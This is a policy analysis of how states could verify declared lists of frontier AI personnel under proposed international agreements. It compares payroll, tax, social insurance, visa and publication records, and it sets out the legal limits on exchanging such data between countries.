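# Checking a state's list of AI staff against payroll, social insurance, visa and professional-network records

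## What would a list of AI staff claim, and what would checking it involve?

Several research groups have drafted international agreements to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. None is in force. Under all of these drafts, a state that holds back will want to know that its rivals are holding back too, and it has little reason to take their word for it. Arms control agreements have long dealt with this problem by requiring each state to declare what it has and letting someone else compare the declaration with other evidence.

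States could do the same for people. Each would submit the name, employer and role of everyone on its territory who works on frontier AI. This document is a *personnel declaration*, or simply the list. The *declaring state* submits it and the *verifier* checks it. The verifier might be a rival government, an international body or a third party that both sides accept. It could check the list against records that already exist for other purposes. Employers report wages to tax and social insurance agencies, consulates issue visas to foreign workers, and workers put their names on profiles, papers and patents.

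### Why names, when chips are easier to count

Most proposals begin with hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and put all but the smallest groups of AI chips under inspection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their draft also bans some research, because a limit on chips alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run one twenty-seventh the size could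 reach the same capability after three years.

Research is much harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. People with the skill to advance frontier AI research are scarcer than such clusters. That is the main reason to track these people, at least until AI systems do most of the research.

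Scher expects an agreement to require high-risk organisations and individuals to declare themselves and accept monitoring. A national list of names would extend that requirement only slightly, though none of these sources describes one. The list would not replace controls on chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project will eventually need more hardware, which makes it easier to find by other means.

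### True entries and missing people

A state that submits a list of AI staff claims that the list is correct and complete. It is correct if every person on it exists, works for the employer given and does the job described. An entry that gets any of these wrong is a *false entry*. The list is complete if it names every *covered person*, that is, everyone the agreement requires the state to list. Leaving out a covered person is an *omission*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of large-scale computing in the same way, into confirming that declared uses of chips comply with the rules and ruling out undeclared uses.

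Suppose a state declares 3,000 people, all accurately, but leaves out a secret team of 60. The team's members used to work for companies on the list and are now paid by a state institute with an inconspicuous name. Sixty is small for a secret project, but not implausibly small. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 85 core contributors by Baker and colleagues' count, which excludes Microsoft's staff. The state's list is 98% complete and every entry is correct, so the violation consists entirely of omitting the other 2%.

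Suppose the state had falsified 60 of its 3,000 entries instead of omitting 60 people. An inspector who drew 150 names at random and checked each one thoroughly would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. The inspector can check an entry because it gives a name, an employer and a job that somebody can confirm or contradict. The same method cannot find the 60 omitted people, even if the inspector checks all 3,000 entries, because they are not on the list.

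To find people missing from the list, the verifier has to look outside it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) names the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" as one of the challenges of checking AI agreements. It argues that a state can prove it complies with rules on how it uses AI models only if there is some credible way to limit what the verifier must examine. For people, that means a second roster, such as everyone in the country who has written a machine-learning paper in the past five years. The verifier then asks about each person who is on the roster but not on the list. Most of the answers will be innocent, for example that the person has moved to a bank, teaches or has retired.

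One confirmed omission proves that the list is incomplete. If a check finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the records were to reveal an omission, and a state hiding a team can choose people who appear in few of them. Baker and colleagues raise a similar worry about interviews and whistleblowing, which a violator could make less effective by using a small, well-vetted and closely watched group.

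Both checks also depend on a definition of AI staff that does not yet exist. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, but they warn that the companies define "contributor" differently and probably leave out data-centre technicians, suppliers' staff and product teams. Unless the agreement settles whether these groups count, a state could leave several hundred technicians off its list in good faith, and a verifier could not tell whether the state was hiding them.

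### What the drafts provide

The proposals for tracking researchers are brief. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give "tracking of relevant personnel" a short entry among the intelligence operations that could help locate AI hardware. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, and say that "various measures", which they do not specify, could confirm that these people are not helping a covert national project.

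Article IX of the 2025 MIRI draft goes further. Each state would set up or empower an agency that stays in touch with researchers working close to the banned topics. An international body would develop ways to verify the ban, which could include monitoring the employment status of people who previously worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. The other options are interviews and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Because employment monitoring would cover past work, it would still apply to the sixty in the invented state after they left their old employers, whereas a list of current AI staff covers them only if the state admits what they do now.

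Another version of *Article IX*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has "employment status and whereabouts". Adding whereabouts would extend the checks beyond employer and tax records to border crossings and perhaps home addresses.

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. It was founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in contact with foreign scientists. The comparison is loose because the centre offered scientists work they had reason to want, and a sponsor learns where people work by supporting them. A verifier has no such help when a state wants to hide sixty people.

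*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance and five include protection for whistleblowers. Only two include monitoring of researchers' employment, and both are the MIRI texts just described, with Aaron Scher as first author. So this is one group's idea, and the other authors leave it out of their proposals without arguing against it there.

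None of these texts specifies which records to use. Scher's 2026 paper catalogues 28 ways to verify research restrictions but has no separate entry for employment monitoring. Its closest remark is that states might use financial intelligence to detect hiring. Baker and colleagues list financial audits as a supplementary measure and add that a state could forge the documents, though this would be harder where employees can report the forgery.

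### How many people the list might cover

The number of people to check depends on whom the agreement covers, and estimates range from hundreds to tens of millions. Scher and colleagues give several in their notes to Article IX, some much better supported than others.

The smallest group is the people critical to frontier development, whom they put in the hundreds. Their evidence is an interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, guessed that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. With so few, a verifier could assign an analyst to every name and would hardly need to match databases. Deciding who belongs in the group is harder, because Luan was describing a personal judgement, which payroll records don't include.

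The next group is the technical staff of the leading AI companies, about 5,000 people worldwide. Scher and colleagues added up the names credited in the papers or announcements for six models, from GPT-5 (470) to Kimi K2 (168), and got 2,708. They then rounded up generously to cover Anthropic, xAI and others that publish no usable count. The figure is therefore rough, and it is based on credits rather than employment. This group still suits a personnel declaration best, because a handful of employers account for most of it. A computer could compare 5,000 names with several sets of records, and people could look into the mismatches. The invented state's 3,000 would make it one of the leading AI powers.

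About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Most would not be covered persons; they include students, academics and engineers who work on narrow applications. A roster of this size is more useful for finding omissions from the state's list than as a staff list itself, since a hidden team probably includes people who once went to such conferences. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure for the researchers who matter.

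Larger counts include many people who are not AI researchers. Chip and chip-equipment companies employ around a million people, but that total covers their whole workforces, including 263,000 people at Samsung. Scher and colleagues suggest that watching these companies would be cheaper than watching the individuals. People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions, too many for any state to list usefully. That range is a guess based on figures such as the 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

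The number of false leads grows with the size of the group searched, while the number of hidden people stays at sixty. Suppose a comparison of records wrongly flags one innocent person in every hundred. Among 5,000 people that makes 50 false leads, which a small office could clear in weeks. Among 70,000 it makes 700, and among 10 million it makes 100,000.

### The records a verifier might use

Some of the candidate sources are *administrative records*, which a government keeps to run a programme such as tax, social insurance or immigration. Others belong to companies or are public. The sources differ in what they contain and how often they are wrong, but a verifier who doubts the declaring state's honesty should first establish who handles them.

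| Record | Who creates it | Who holds it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The employer | The employer and any payroll contractor | The employer, alone or on the state's orders |
| Tax and social insurance filings | The employer, usually from its payroll | Agencies of the declaring state | The employer before filing, the state afterwards |
| Visas and work permits | The applicant, often a sponsoring employer, and the issuing office | The state that issues them | The issuing state, which is a foreign one when the declaring state's citizens go abroad |
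| Entry and exit records | Border officers and airlines | Each state for its own border; airlines for their bookings | Each state, but only in its own copy |
| Professional profiles, such as LinkedIn's | The person | The platform, and companies that have copied its pages | The person at any time, though older copies may survive |
| Papers and model credits | The authors and their employer | Publishers, online archives, libraries and readers | The employer or the state before publication, hardly anyone afterwards |
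| Patents | The inventors and their employer's lawyers | Patent offices, often in several countries | The state, by keeping an application secret; each office in its own register |

The last column concerns *independence*. Two sources are independent when a mistake or falsification in one does not make the same fault more likely in the other. Payroll and tax filings often amount to one source, because the employer copies the second from the first. If the institute in the invented state enters its sixty researchers as maintenance engineers on its payroll, the same job title will appear in its tax filings, and the verifier will learn nothing from the match. The false payroll entry would not change a paper that some of the sixty published three years ago, which has their names and old employer on the first page and is stored on servers in other countries.

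## What do payroll, tax and social insurance records show about who works on AI?

In many countries, employers' tax filings have no space for a job title, so the tax office would never see the institute's false one. Tax agencies collect how much a person earned and who paid them. Social insurance agencies collect what they need to calculate a pension or an unemployment benefit. Neither needs to know what work the person does. A verifier with full access to these records could confirm fairly quickly that a listed person exists and works for the given employer, but would have to infer the person's job from other evidence.

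### The path of one salary

When an American AI company pays a researcher $400,000 a year, its payroll software subtracts income tax and the researcher's Social Security and Medicare contributions each payday, and adds the company's own contributions. The company sends this money to the Treasury with totals for its whole staff but no names. Each quarter it sends the state's unemployment insurance agency a list of its employees with their Social Security numbers and wages. In January it gives the researcher a Form W-2 showing the past year's pay and tax, and sends a copy to the Social Security Administration, which shares it with the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service. By mid-April the researcher files an annual tax return, which adds any other income and settles the difference between the tax withheld and the tax due.

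The annual tax return has a box for the taxpayer's occupation. A researcher can write "engineer" or "consultant" there without changing the tax owed.

Most of the figures in these documents come from the company's payroll, but the researcher is a partial check on them. Future benefits depend on recorded earnings, so a researcher who sees too little pay on their W-2 has a reason to complain, unless they are cooperating in the concealment.

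Economists already use W-2s to follow careers. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026), a study of workforce training programmes, adds up each person's wages across employers and detects job changes from the employer identification number on each form. It also identifies the person's neighbourhood from the addresses on tax forms. The study counts anyone without a W-2 as having earned nothing that year and leaves out self-employment, so a self-employed consultant to an AI laboratory would look the same in these data as someone unemployed all year.

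### What employers report in four countries

The United States has an annual federal system and a separate quarterly state one. Britain, Germany and China each collect similar information on a different schedule.

| Filing | When the employer files | Pay recorded | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US form W-2 | Once a year, by the end of January | All taxable wages for the year | No, for salaried researchers |
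| US state wage records | Every quarter | Wages for the quarter | Only in a few states |
| UK Real Time Information | On or before each payday | Pay and deductions, for the period and the year to date | No |
| German social insurance notifications | When a job starts and ends, and once a year | Earnings up to a ceiling | Yes, as a code |
| Chinese income tax withholding | Every month | Income for the month and the year to date | Not in the routine filing |
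| Chinese social insurance | Every month | A contribution base, usually capped at three times the local average wage | Not in the routine filing |

Britain's system is the fastest. Employers report each employee's name, date of birth, National Insurance number and pay by payday, so a new recruit normally appears in the tax authority's data within a month. In the United States, somebody who starts work in February does not appear on a W-2 until the following January.

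Germany's notifications are the most informative about the job itself. Each contains a nine-digit key. The first five digits give the occupation, with the fifth grading its difficulty from unskilled to highly complex work. The remaining digits cover schooling, vocational or university training, whether the worker comes from a temporary employment agency, and the type of contract. The key would identify someone as a software developer, but it would not show whether they design frontier models or write software for a bank. The employer chooses the key, which does not affect contributions, so nobody has much reason to correct a careless entry. The notifications also leave out civil servants, who have their own pension system and include many German professors.

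An employer's internal payroll is often more useful than anything the employer files, because it may include a job title, a department and a manager. Many companies hire a payroll contractor, so a second organisation may have a copy.

### Finding known researchers in wage records

Economists who study scientists also lack a reliable field for occupation, so they start with people whose work they know from another source and then look for their wages. This requires deciding which entries in different datasets refer to the same person, which statisticians call *record linkage*.

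Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to wage records for 42,000 AI researchers in the United States between 2001 and 2021. They took names from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic publications, and counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI and neighbouring topics than in any other field. The wages came from the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme, in which the Census Bureau combines the states' quarterly records. According to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), the programme uses Social Security numbers to follow workers from one employer to the next, with a lag of four to six months. The programme's data include the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation.

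A paper gives an author's name and institution but not the birth date or home address usually needed for a good match. Akcigit and colleagues therefore first searched for people with the right name living within 50 miles of the institution, which often produced several candidates. They then found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers and kept the candidate whom that employer had paid within two years of the paper's publication. Economists had developed this method to match patent inventors with their employers, and the team used those earlier matches to add each AI researcher's patents.

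They matched 63% of paper-author pairs, and at least one author on 81% of papers. Some of the unmatched authors lived more than 50 miles away or listed an honorary post. Others were hard to identify because the database had shortened their names; 16% of its authors have a single-letter first or last name.

If the sixty hidden researchers in the invented state had each published one paper, a verifier with a 63% match rate would find about 38 of them in the wage records, and it needs to find only one. But Akcigit and colleagues worked inside the Census Bureau, and employers had no reason to falsify the records to mislead them. A foreign verifier would have neither advantage. Checking the people on the list should be easier than finding people left off it, because an agreement could require the state to give each listed person's date of birth and tax number.

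### People who never publish

Many people who work on research are never named on a paper. UMETRICS, a data system at the University of Michigan, identifies some of them from university payroll records, which show whom each research grant paid. In *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg started with 3,143 grant leaders who had presented at major AI conferences. Grant payments linked these leaders to more than 46,000 other people, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. A verifier could build a much larger roster this way than from publications alone, but many people on it would have only a slight connection with AI, and each would be a possible false lead.

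The Industries of Ideas project, as Owen Smith (2024) outlines it, uses publications to identify the field, UMETRICS to identify everyone on the grants, and state wage records to identify their later employers. Ohio is piloting the approach. An earlier study, which Lane and colleagues cite and helped to write, linked UMETRICS to Census data for doctoral graduates of eight universities. Almost 40% of the graduates supported by research grants went into industry, often to large, high-paying employers.

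UMETRICS has substantial gaps. It covers about 41% of the US government's research spending at universities. The version inside the Census Bureau, which has the identifiers needed to link it to wage data, covers 31 universities up to 2018, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NCSES, the foundation's statistical office, compared UMETRICS with a survey of new doctorates at universities that took part fully. UMETRICS included only 39% to 45% of the people who graduated between 2014 and 2017. Some of the others probably lived on fellowships or teaching pay and never appeared on a grant.

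Highly trained people also move, which takes them out of local records. When the University of Texas System looked for its graduates in Texas wage records, it found 70% to 84% of those with bachelor's and professional degrees but only 33% of those with PhDs, so it turned to national data (Association for Institutional Research, 2019). National records have the same weakness, since a researcher who takes a job in Toronto stops appearing in American wage data. *Estimating the Potential Impact of Combined Race and Ethnicity Reporting* (2024), which uses the Census Bureau's linked wage data, notes that the data do not record years without earnings, so analysts infer them from the absence of any report. A verifier who found no wages for a former AI researcher would have to work out whether the person had emigrated, retired, become self-employed or joined a project that the state was hiding.

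### Inferring the job from employer, pay and past work

Official industry codes are a poor way to find AI employers. Lane and colleagues report that Texas applied a new federal code for AI companies in February 2024 and found 298 firms with a total of 1,021 workers, far too few to describe AI work in the state. Their own method, which follows people instead of codes, suggests that public investment in AI research affects more than 36 million American workers, far too many to help anyone check a list. A verifier would do better to name the employers that matter and ask who is on their payrolls. The payroll of a company that does only AI would give a list of staff with some lawyers and accountants to remove, while Amazon's would list mostly warehouse workers.

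Pay narrows the search further, but mainly at the top. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million in 2021, measured in 2015 dollars, against $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities. Hardly anyone in an ordinary technical job earns $1.94 million, so a search by pay might find many of the small group that David Luan had in mind. Most AI researchers earn far less. Between 2011 and 2021, men in industry averaged $158,000 and women $113,000, and many software engineers and managers earn similar amounts.

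Germany's notifications would not help with a search by pay, because they record pay only up to a cap, which is just over €100,000 a year in 2026. Chinese social insurance records have a similar cap, but income tax filings there show the full salary. Where full pay is available, it can also contradict a job title. If the sixty researchers kept their old salaries at the state institute, its payroll would list sixty maintenance engineers with salaries far above the norm for that job.

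Past employment is probably the most useful of these clues. Suppose 300 people leave the invented state's declared AI companies in a year, and most spread out across banks, universities and start-ups. An obscure institute that hired sixty of them would stand out, whatever job titles it gave them. The state could divide the team among several employers to make the pattern harder to spot, but the verifier would still know which 300 people to ask about.

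Wage records are especially valuable because they still cover people who have stopped publishing. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from universities to industry with others who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish in a given year and wrote roughly 65% fewer papers than those in universities. A roster based only on recent papers would gradually lose these people, but their employers would still report their wages.

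The verifier should look at every job a person holds, not only the main one. Among American AI researchers whose main job was at a university, 11.5% had more than one job between 2017 and 2021, up from 9.9% in the preceding years. The true share is higher, because the data exclude consulting fees.

### China's public counts of insured employees

In China, a verifier could get some idea of an employer's size without confidential records. Companies file an annual report with the market regulator that includes the number of employees they enrol in social insurance, and commercial databases such as Tianyancha copy this number into searchable company profiles. The number cannot confirm that a named person works at a company, but a verifier could compare it with the number of people the list assigns to that company.

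The insured headcounts reported for Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, are plausible. GMT8 Press' *Intelligent Atlas has increased its number of insured individuals by 14 times* (2026), a news item whose title mistranslates the company's name, reports that Zhipu's main company had 43 insured employees in 2019 and 647 in 2024. If China declared 100 people at Zhipu for 2024, the verifier would have good reason to ask what the other 547 did. If it declared 900, the verifier would ask which company insured the other 253.

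Such a comparison can be very misleading, as the figures for DeepSeek show. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a profile by a business intelligence company, gives DeepSeek 139 research and development staff. It also reproduces registry entries that list four insured employees at the parent company in Hangzhou and 14 at its Beijing subsidiary. A verifier who relied on those entries would count 18 insured people against an accurate list of 139, and might conclude that the other 121 names were false.

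There are at least two innocent explanations. Exovera dated its profile 31 January 2025, months before the deadline for companies to report on 2024, so the counts probably describe 2023, the year DeepSeek began. Related companies may also have insured some of the staff. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund, and two High-Flyer companies had 36 and 76 insured employees. Adding them brings the total to 130, but that includes people who worked for the fund, and the total doesn't show how many were AI researchers.

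The registry lists the two High-Flyer companies under capital market services, so a search for AI or software firms would miss them. Exovera refers to more than 30 companies connected with DeepSeek, its founders and its investors. A verifier would have to map the whole group and find out which company employs whom before relying on the insured counts.

### Ordinary reasons why honest records disagree

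Much AI work happens outside standard employment. An American company reports a contractor's fees to the tax authority on a separate form, the 1099, and does not report them to the state unemployment agency, so the contractor appears in federal tax data but not in quarterly wage records. Akcigit and colleagues warn that their method misses doctoral students whose stipends do not count as wages. In China, records can change long after the work was done. Contractors who prove that they were really employees can demand unpaid social insurance contributions back to their first day, according to Baker McKenzie's *Overall risk information*, so a check in March might find no contributions for someone who has a full history by December.

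Other people work at one organisation but are employed by another. A labour agency may employ an engineer who spends every day at an AI laboratory. Small American companies often share employment with a payroll firm, whose identification number then appears on the W-2. A seconded researcher usually stays on the home employer's payroll, and if the secondment is abroad, social insurance contributions may continue in the home country for years. Large companies also hire through foreign subsidiaries, so a researcher in Google's London office appears in British records under a British company and may not appear in American ones. Government staff can also be recorded separately. American federal agencies do not report wages through the states, and the Census Bureau gets data on a large share of their civilian staff from the government's personnel office.

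Pay is an unreliable sign of who works on AI when employees receive shares or options. American wage records include the value of shares when they vest and of options when an employee exercises them, but leave out options that the employee still holds. Someone working on AI at a private start-up may therefore appear modestly paid for four years and then appear to earn several million dollars in one quarter. A search for very high pay would miss this person until that quarter, and would then also pick up employees who don't work on AI, such as a marketer who joined early.

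Delays and clerical mistakes also make these records less reliable. An employer may file late, or correct a return after the agency has passed the data on. One wrong digit in a Social Security number can divide a person's work history between two records, so that one worker seems to leave and another seems to arrive. These errors are usually harmless in national statistics, but they can mislead a verifier who is looking for individuals.

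If such causes affected 5% of the invented state's 3,000 listed staff, the verifier would find 150 people whose wage record is missing or shows an unexpected employer, even though every entry on the list is true. That is more than twice the size of the hidden team, and someone would have to investigate each case. An agreement could reduce the number considerably by requiring the state to list both the laboratory where each person works and the legal entity that pays them, and to mark contractors, students and secondees.

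## Can one state obtain another's tax and social insurance records?

Governments exchange tax and social insurance records about millions of people every year, but they do it to collect tax and pay benefits. A tax authority would have no duty to answer a foreign request for help checking a list of AI staff, and a US official who answered one could go to prison. The existing systems show what a new agreement could copy and which rules it would have to change.

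### What tax treaties allow

Most exchange of tax records is based on two texts. One is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988), written jointly with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. A 2010 amendment opened it to other countries, and around 150 jurisdictions now take part. The other is Article 26 of the OECD Model Tax Convention, a template that pairs of countries adapt for their own tax treaties. The two texts overlap heavily, and according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, their shared provisions should generally have the same meaning.

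Tax authorities can exchange information on request, automatically under a standing arrangement, or spontaneously when one finds something another would want. In each case the information must be "foreseeably relevant" to administering or enforcing tax law. This test is generous within tax matters, since the OECD's *Commentary on Article 26 Concerning the Exchange of Information* requires only a reasonable possibility that the information will prove relevant. Once the requesting state has explained the relevance, the other state cannot refuse merely because it disagrees.

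The test does exclude "fishing expeditions", which are speculative requests with no apparent connection to an open inquiry. A state may ask about a group of people it cannot name, but it must describe the group and give factual grounds for thinking that its members broke tax law. In an OECD example, a state may refuse to name all the account holders at a certain bank who live in the requesting state if the only reason given is that the bank has many foreign customers. A request for everyone on the payroll of an obscure institute because it might employ AI researchers would be just as speculative and would have nothing to do with tax.

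Tax agreements cover social insurance less fully than income tax. The convention includes compulsory social security contributions, but a state that has not put its own contributions under the convention can opt out of helping with them. Bilateral treaties based on the OECD model mostly concern taxes on income and capital. The latest update to the model (OECD, 2025) keeps the rule that social security charges do not count as taxes on wages when they are directly linked to the payer's benefits. A tax authority could still ask for contribution records that bear on somebody's income tax.

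The convention is probably no use to the United States and China, the two countries most likely to need such checks. The United States has ratified only the original text, and China, which belongs to neither organisation, could join only the amended one. They have a bilateral income tax treaty, signed in 1984, but its article on exchanging information is limited to tax purposes.

### A request for fifty work histories

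Suppose a neighbouring government wants to know where fifty of the 300 people who left the invented state's declared AI companies have gone. It asks for each person's employers, dates of employment and pay over the past five years. Both countries belong to the amended convention.

The request would have to come from the "competent authority" the neighbour has named under the convention, usually the tax authority or finance ministry, and not from its foreign ministry. That authority would have to identify the fifty people, which is easy because it has their names, and show that it had first tried the sources available at home.

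The request would then fail because the neighbour wants to know whether the fifty have joined a secret AI project, which has no bearing on anyone's tax. The invented state could refuse all fifty at once and would only have to give its reason.

Suppose four of the fifty used to work in the neighbouring state, and its tax authority is already investigating whether they declared all their income. The authority could properly ask the invented state about those four. The invented state would have to answer even if it had no use of its own for the information, and would have to collect from employers anything missing from its tax files. The neighbour might also make up similar inquiries into the other 46. That could work for a while, since the invented state cannot reject a request just because it doubts the explanation given. But the tax authority would break the treaty's secrecy rules as soon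 as it passed the answers to the officials checking the list, and the invented state could then suspend its help.

The invented state could also try to withhold information about the four as trade secrets, but the OECD reads this exception narrowly and does not normally count financial records as secrets. State secrecy would be a better excuse, because the OECD accepts that a state may withhold sensitive information held by its secret services if disclosure would harm its vital interests. If one of the four had joined the hidden team, the state could use this exception for that person and answer for the other three. But the refusal would show the neighbour whom to investigate, so it would be safer to send a false employer's name.

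A state also does not have to supply information that the requesting state could not obtain under its own laws or in its normal administration. Germany might therefore decline to give the United States the occupation codes in German social insurance notifications, because most American employers file nothing comparable. The OECD warns that applying this rule too strictly would obstruct the exchange of information, so the United States could dispute a refusal.

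The answers might also come slowly. The OECD offers treaty partners optional deadlines of two months for information the tax authority already holds and six months for information it has to collect. Under the convention, a state may declare that it will tell its residents or nationals before it sends information about them, which would give a researcher who was helping to hide a project time to prepare a story.

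When the answers about the four arrived, only officials and courts dealing with tax could see them. The Council of Europe convention permits another use if the supplying state's law allows that use and its competent authority agrees, while the OECD model requires the laws of both states to allow it. The invented state could therefore block the use of its own records to catch it cheating. The neighbour would need similar permission to pass the records to another party to the convention. It probably could not pass them to an international verification body at all, because such a body would not be a party.

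The OECD's 2025 update relaxes these rules slightly. Tax officials may use information about one person in another person's tax case without asking the state that sent it. They may also publish statistics based on exchanged records if the figures identify nobody and both states consult and agree that publication would not harm tax administration. A count of former AI staff who had moved to state institutes might qualify, but only if the invented state agreed.

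### Opening American tax records

Section 6103 of the US Internal Revenue Code bars officials from disclosing tax returns and related information, such as the pay and employer on a W-2, unless the Code provides an exception. Congress gave the rule its present form in 1976, after President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against political opponents. A federal employee who deliberately breaks the rule commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison.

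One exception allows disclosure to a foreign competent authority under a tax treaty or another agreement on exchanging tax information. It covers only what the treaty or agreement allows, so all the limits just described apply to American records too.

A treaty on AI could open these records further. The simplest way would be for Congress to add an exception for checking personnel declarations, as it has for child support and student loans. Alternatively, the Senate could approve a treaty whose disclosure clause takes effect without further legislation. When a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts generally apply the later one, so a clear clause should prevail over section 6103. An agreement that the president made alone would provide a much weaker legal basis for disclosure, since the president cannot normally set aside an act of Congress.

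US law already offers a narrower route, because taxpayers can authorise the Internal Revenue Service to disclose their records to a person or organisation they name. An AI agreement could require laboratories to obtain this consent from every covered person, although a court might question whether people who had to sign to keep their jobs had consented freely. The verifier could then check the employer and pay of everyone on the list, but it would learn nothing about people the state had left off, because nobody would have asked them to sign.

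### Exchange without a request

The bar on fishing applies to requests, but the convention also lets states agree to send each other whole categories of information on a regular schedule, without suspecting anyone. Governments have used this power on a very large scale, though the information must still be relevant to tax.

EU tax authorities have automatically exchanged data on employment income since 2015, as the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) describes. They also exchange data on pensions, directors' fees, life insurance and property. This is the closest existing system to one that a verifier of AI staff would want, but it only covers what a country's residents earned elsewhere in the EU. A researcher who lives in Austria and commutes to a laboratory in Munich should appear in the data. Almost everyone on a national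 list of AI staff would be missing, because they live in the country where they work.

The exchange of bank data is much larger. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks identify customers who are tax residents of other countries and report their balances and income to the local tax authority, which forwards the reports to those countries once a year. The OECD says the 2023 exchanges covered about 134 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion, far more entries than a roster of everyone who attends the top AI conferences would have.

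The United States does not take part in the standard and instead has the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 law that requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. Banks that refuse face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. Many foreign banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' privacy laws, so more than 100 governments made agreements with the United States, and most of them now collect the reports and pass them on. This suggests that secrecy laws can change quickly when refusal is expensive. The United States sends its partners less information than it receives, which suggests that reciprocity is hard to get from a powerful state.

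Under these systems, a French bank has little reason to hide a Belgian customer's account from Belgium, and the French tax authority has even less. A check on AI staff would lack this advantage, because a state hiding an AI project would be reporting on itself.

### How well tax authorities use foreign data

The European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) examined how Cyprus, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain handled these exchanges between 2014 and 2019. For employment income and the related categories, the five countries matched between 68% and 99% of incoming data to a taxpayer. The highest rates tended to involve a lot of manual work, although two countries also achieved very good rates with automatic or semi-automatic systems.

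Matching was difficult because the sending country rarely knew the person's tax number in the receiving country. From 2015 to 2017, the data included that number for only 2% of taxpayers, so officials had to rely on names, addresses and birth dates. Bank data included a foreign tax number for 70% of accounts held by individuals, perhaps because the law required banks to record it.

Countries also sent employment and related income data late, an average of twelve months after the end of the tax year. So a researcher who joined a secret project in January 2027 might not appear in another country's files until the end of 2028.

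Much of the information then went unused. The auditors followed 75 items of this income data that the five countries had received in 2016. Tax officials had matched 51 of them to taxpayers, but the auditors found evidence that anyone had used the data in a tax assessment or audit for only 13. The auditors had chosen the items partly by risk, so these proportions may not be typical. More seriously for a verifier, none of the five countries investigated the data it could not match. A tax authority loses some revenue by ignoring an unmatched record, but that record might be a verifier's only evidence of the hidden team.

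Quality has improved since then. The European Commission found that the income and bank data sent between 2018 and 2023 were generally timely and complete, but tax authorities could not match 5% to 15% of the information they received under the EU's first four exchange schemes. At that rate, two to eight of the neighbour's fifty researchers would have no usable record for clerical reasons. A verifier with tax numbers from the list would probably match more records, because it would be searching the files of the country that issued those numbers.

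In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a central system for verifying tax numbers. It would cost national governments about €15 million to €25 million to set up and €4.5 million to €12 million a year to run, with smaller costs for the EU itself. The proposal would also require countries to send whatever income data the relevant national public authorities hold, rather than only what their tax authorities have readily available. Ireland, which chairs the negotiations among member states, wants political agreement by the end of 2026. *The DAC Recast* (2026), a note by the law firm Matheson, treats that target as ambitious.

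The Commission estimates that tax authorities spend about €42 million a year on all the EU's exchange schemes together, while businesses spend about €604 million, mostly on reporting bank accounts. Exchanging the records of a few thousand AI staff would cost far less, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

### Social security records of people who work abroad

Social insurance agencies have their own channels for exchanging records, mainly so that people who move between countries don't pay contributions twice or lose their pensions. The EU's Electronic Exchange of Social Security Information connects thousands of institutions in 32 countries, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They use it to ask one another about benefits, where and when someone has paid contributions, and which country should insure a worker. An institution needs a social security reason to make a request.

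The best-known document in this system is the A1 certificate, which shows that someone working in one country still pays contributions in another. Countries issue several million a year. A French company that sends an engineer to Germany for a year can obtain one from the French authorities, which exempts the engineer from German contributions. The certificate gives the worker's name, the employer, the place of work abroad and the dates, but no job title.

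The A1 would mainly help a verifier clear up false alarms. If the invented state's list placed a researcher at a laboratory where no one was paying that person's contributions, a certificate from a foreign employer could explain the gap. The certificate would not help find people who live, work and pay contributions in one country, as the hidden sixty do.

Outside Europe, countries rely on bilateral agreements. The United States has them with about 30 countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not with China. China has about a dozen, including with the same three countries. An American engineer can therefore get a certificate much like an A1 for an assignment in Seoul but not in Shanghai. Without an agreement, American and Chinese social insurance agencies have no routine for confirming to each other that someone has contributed. Even where agreements exist, they let agencies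 share records only to decide contributions and benefits, not to check an arms control declaration.

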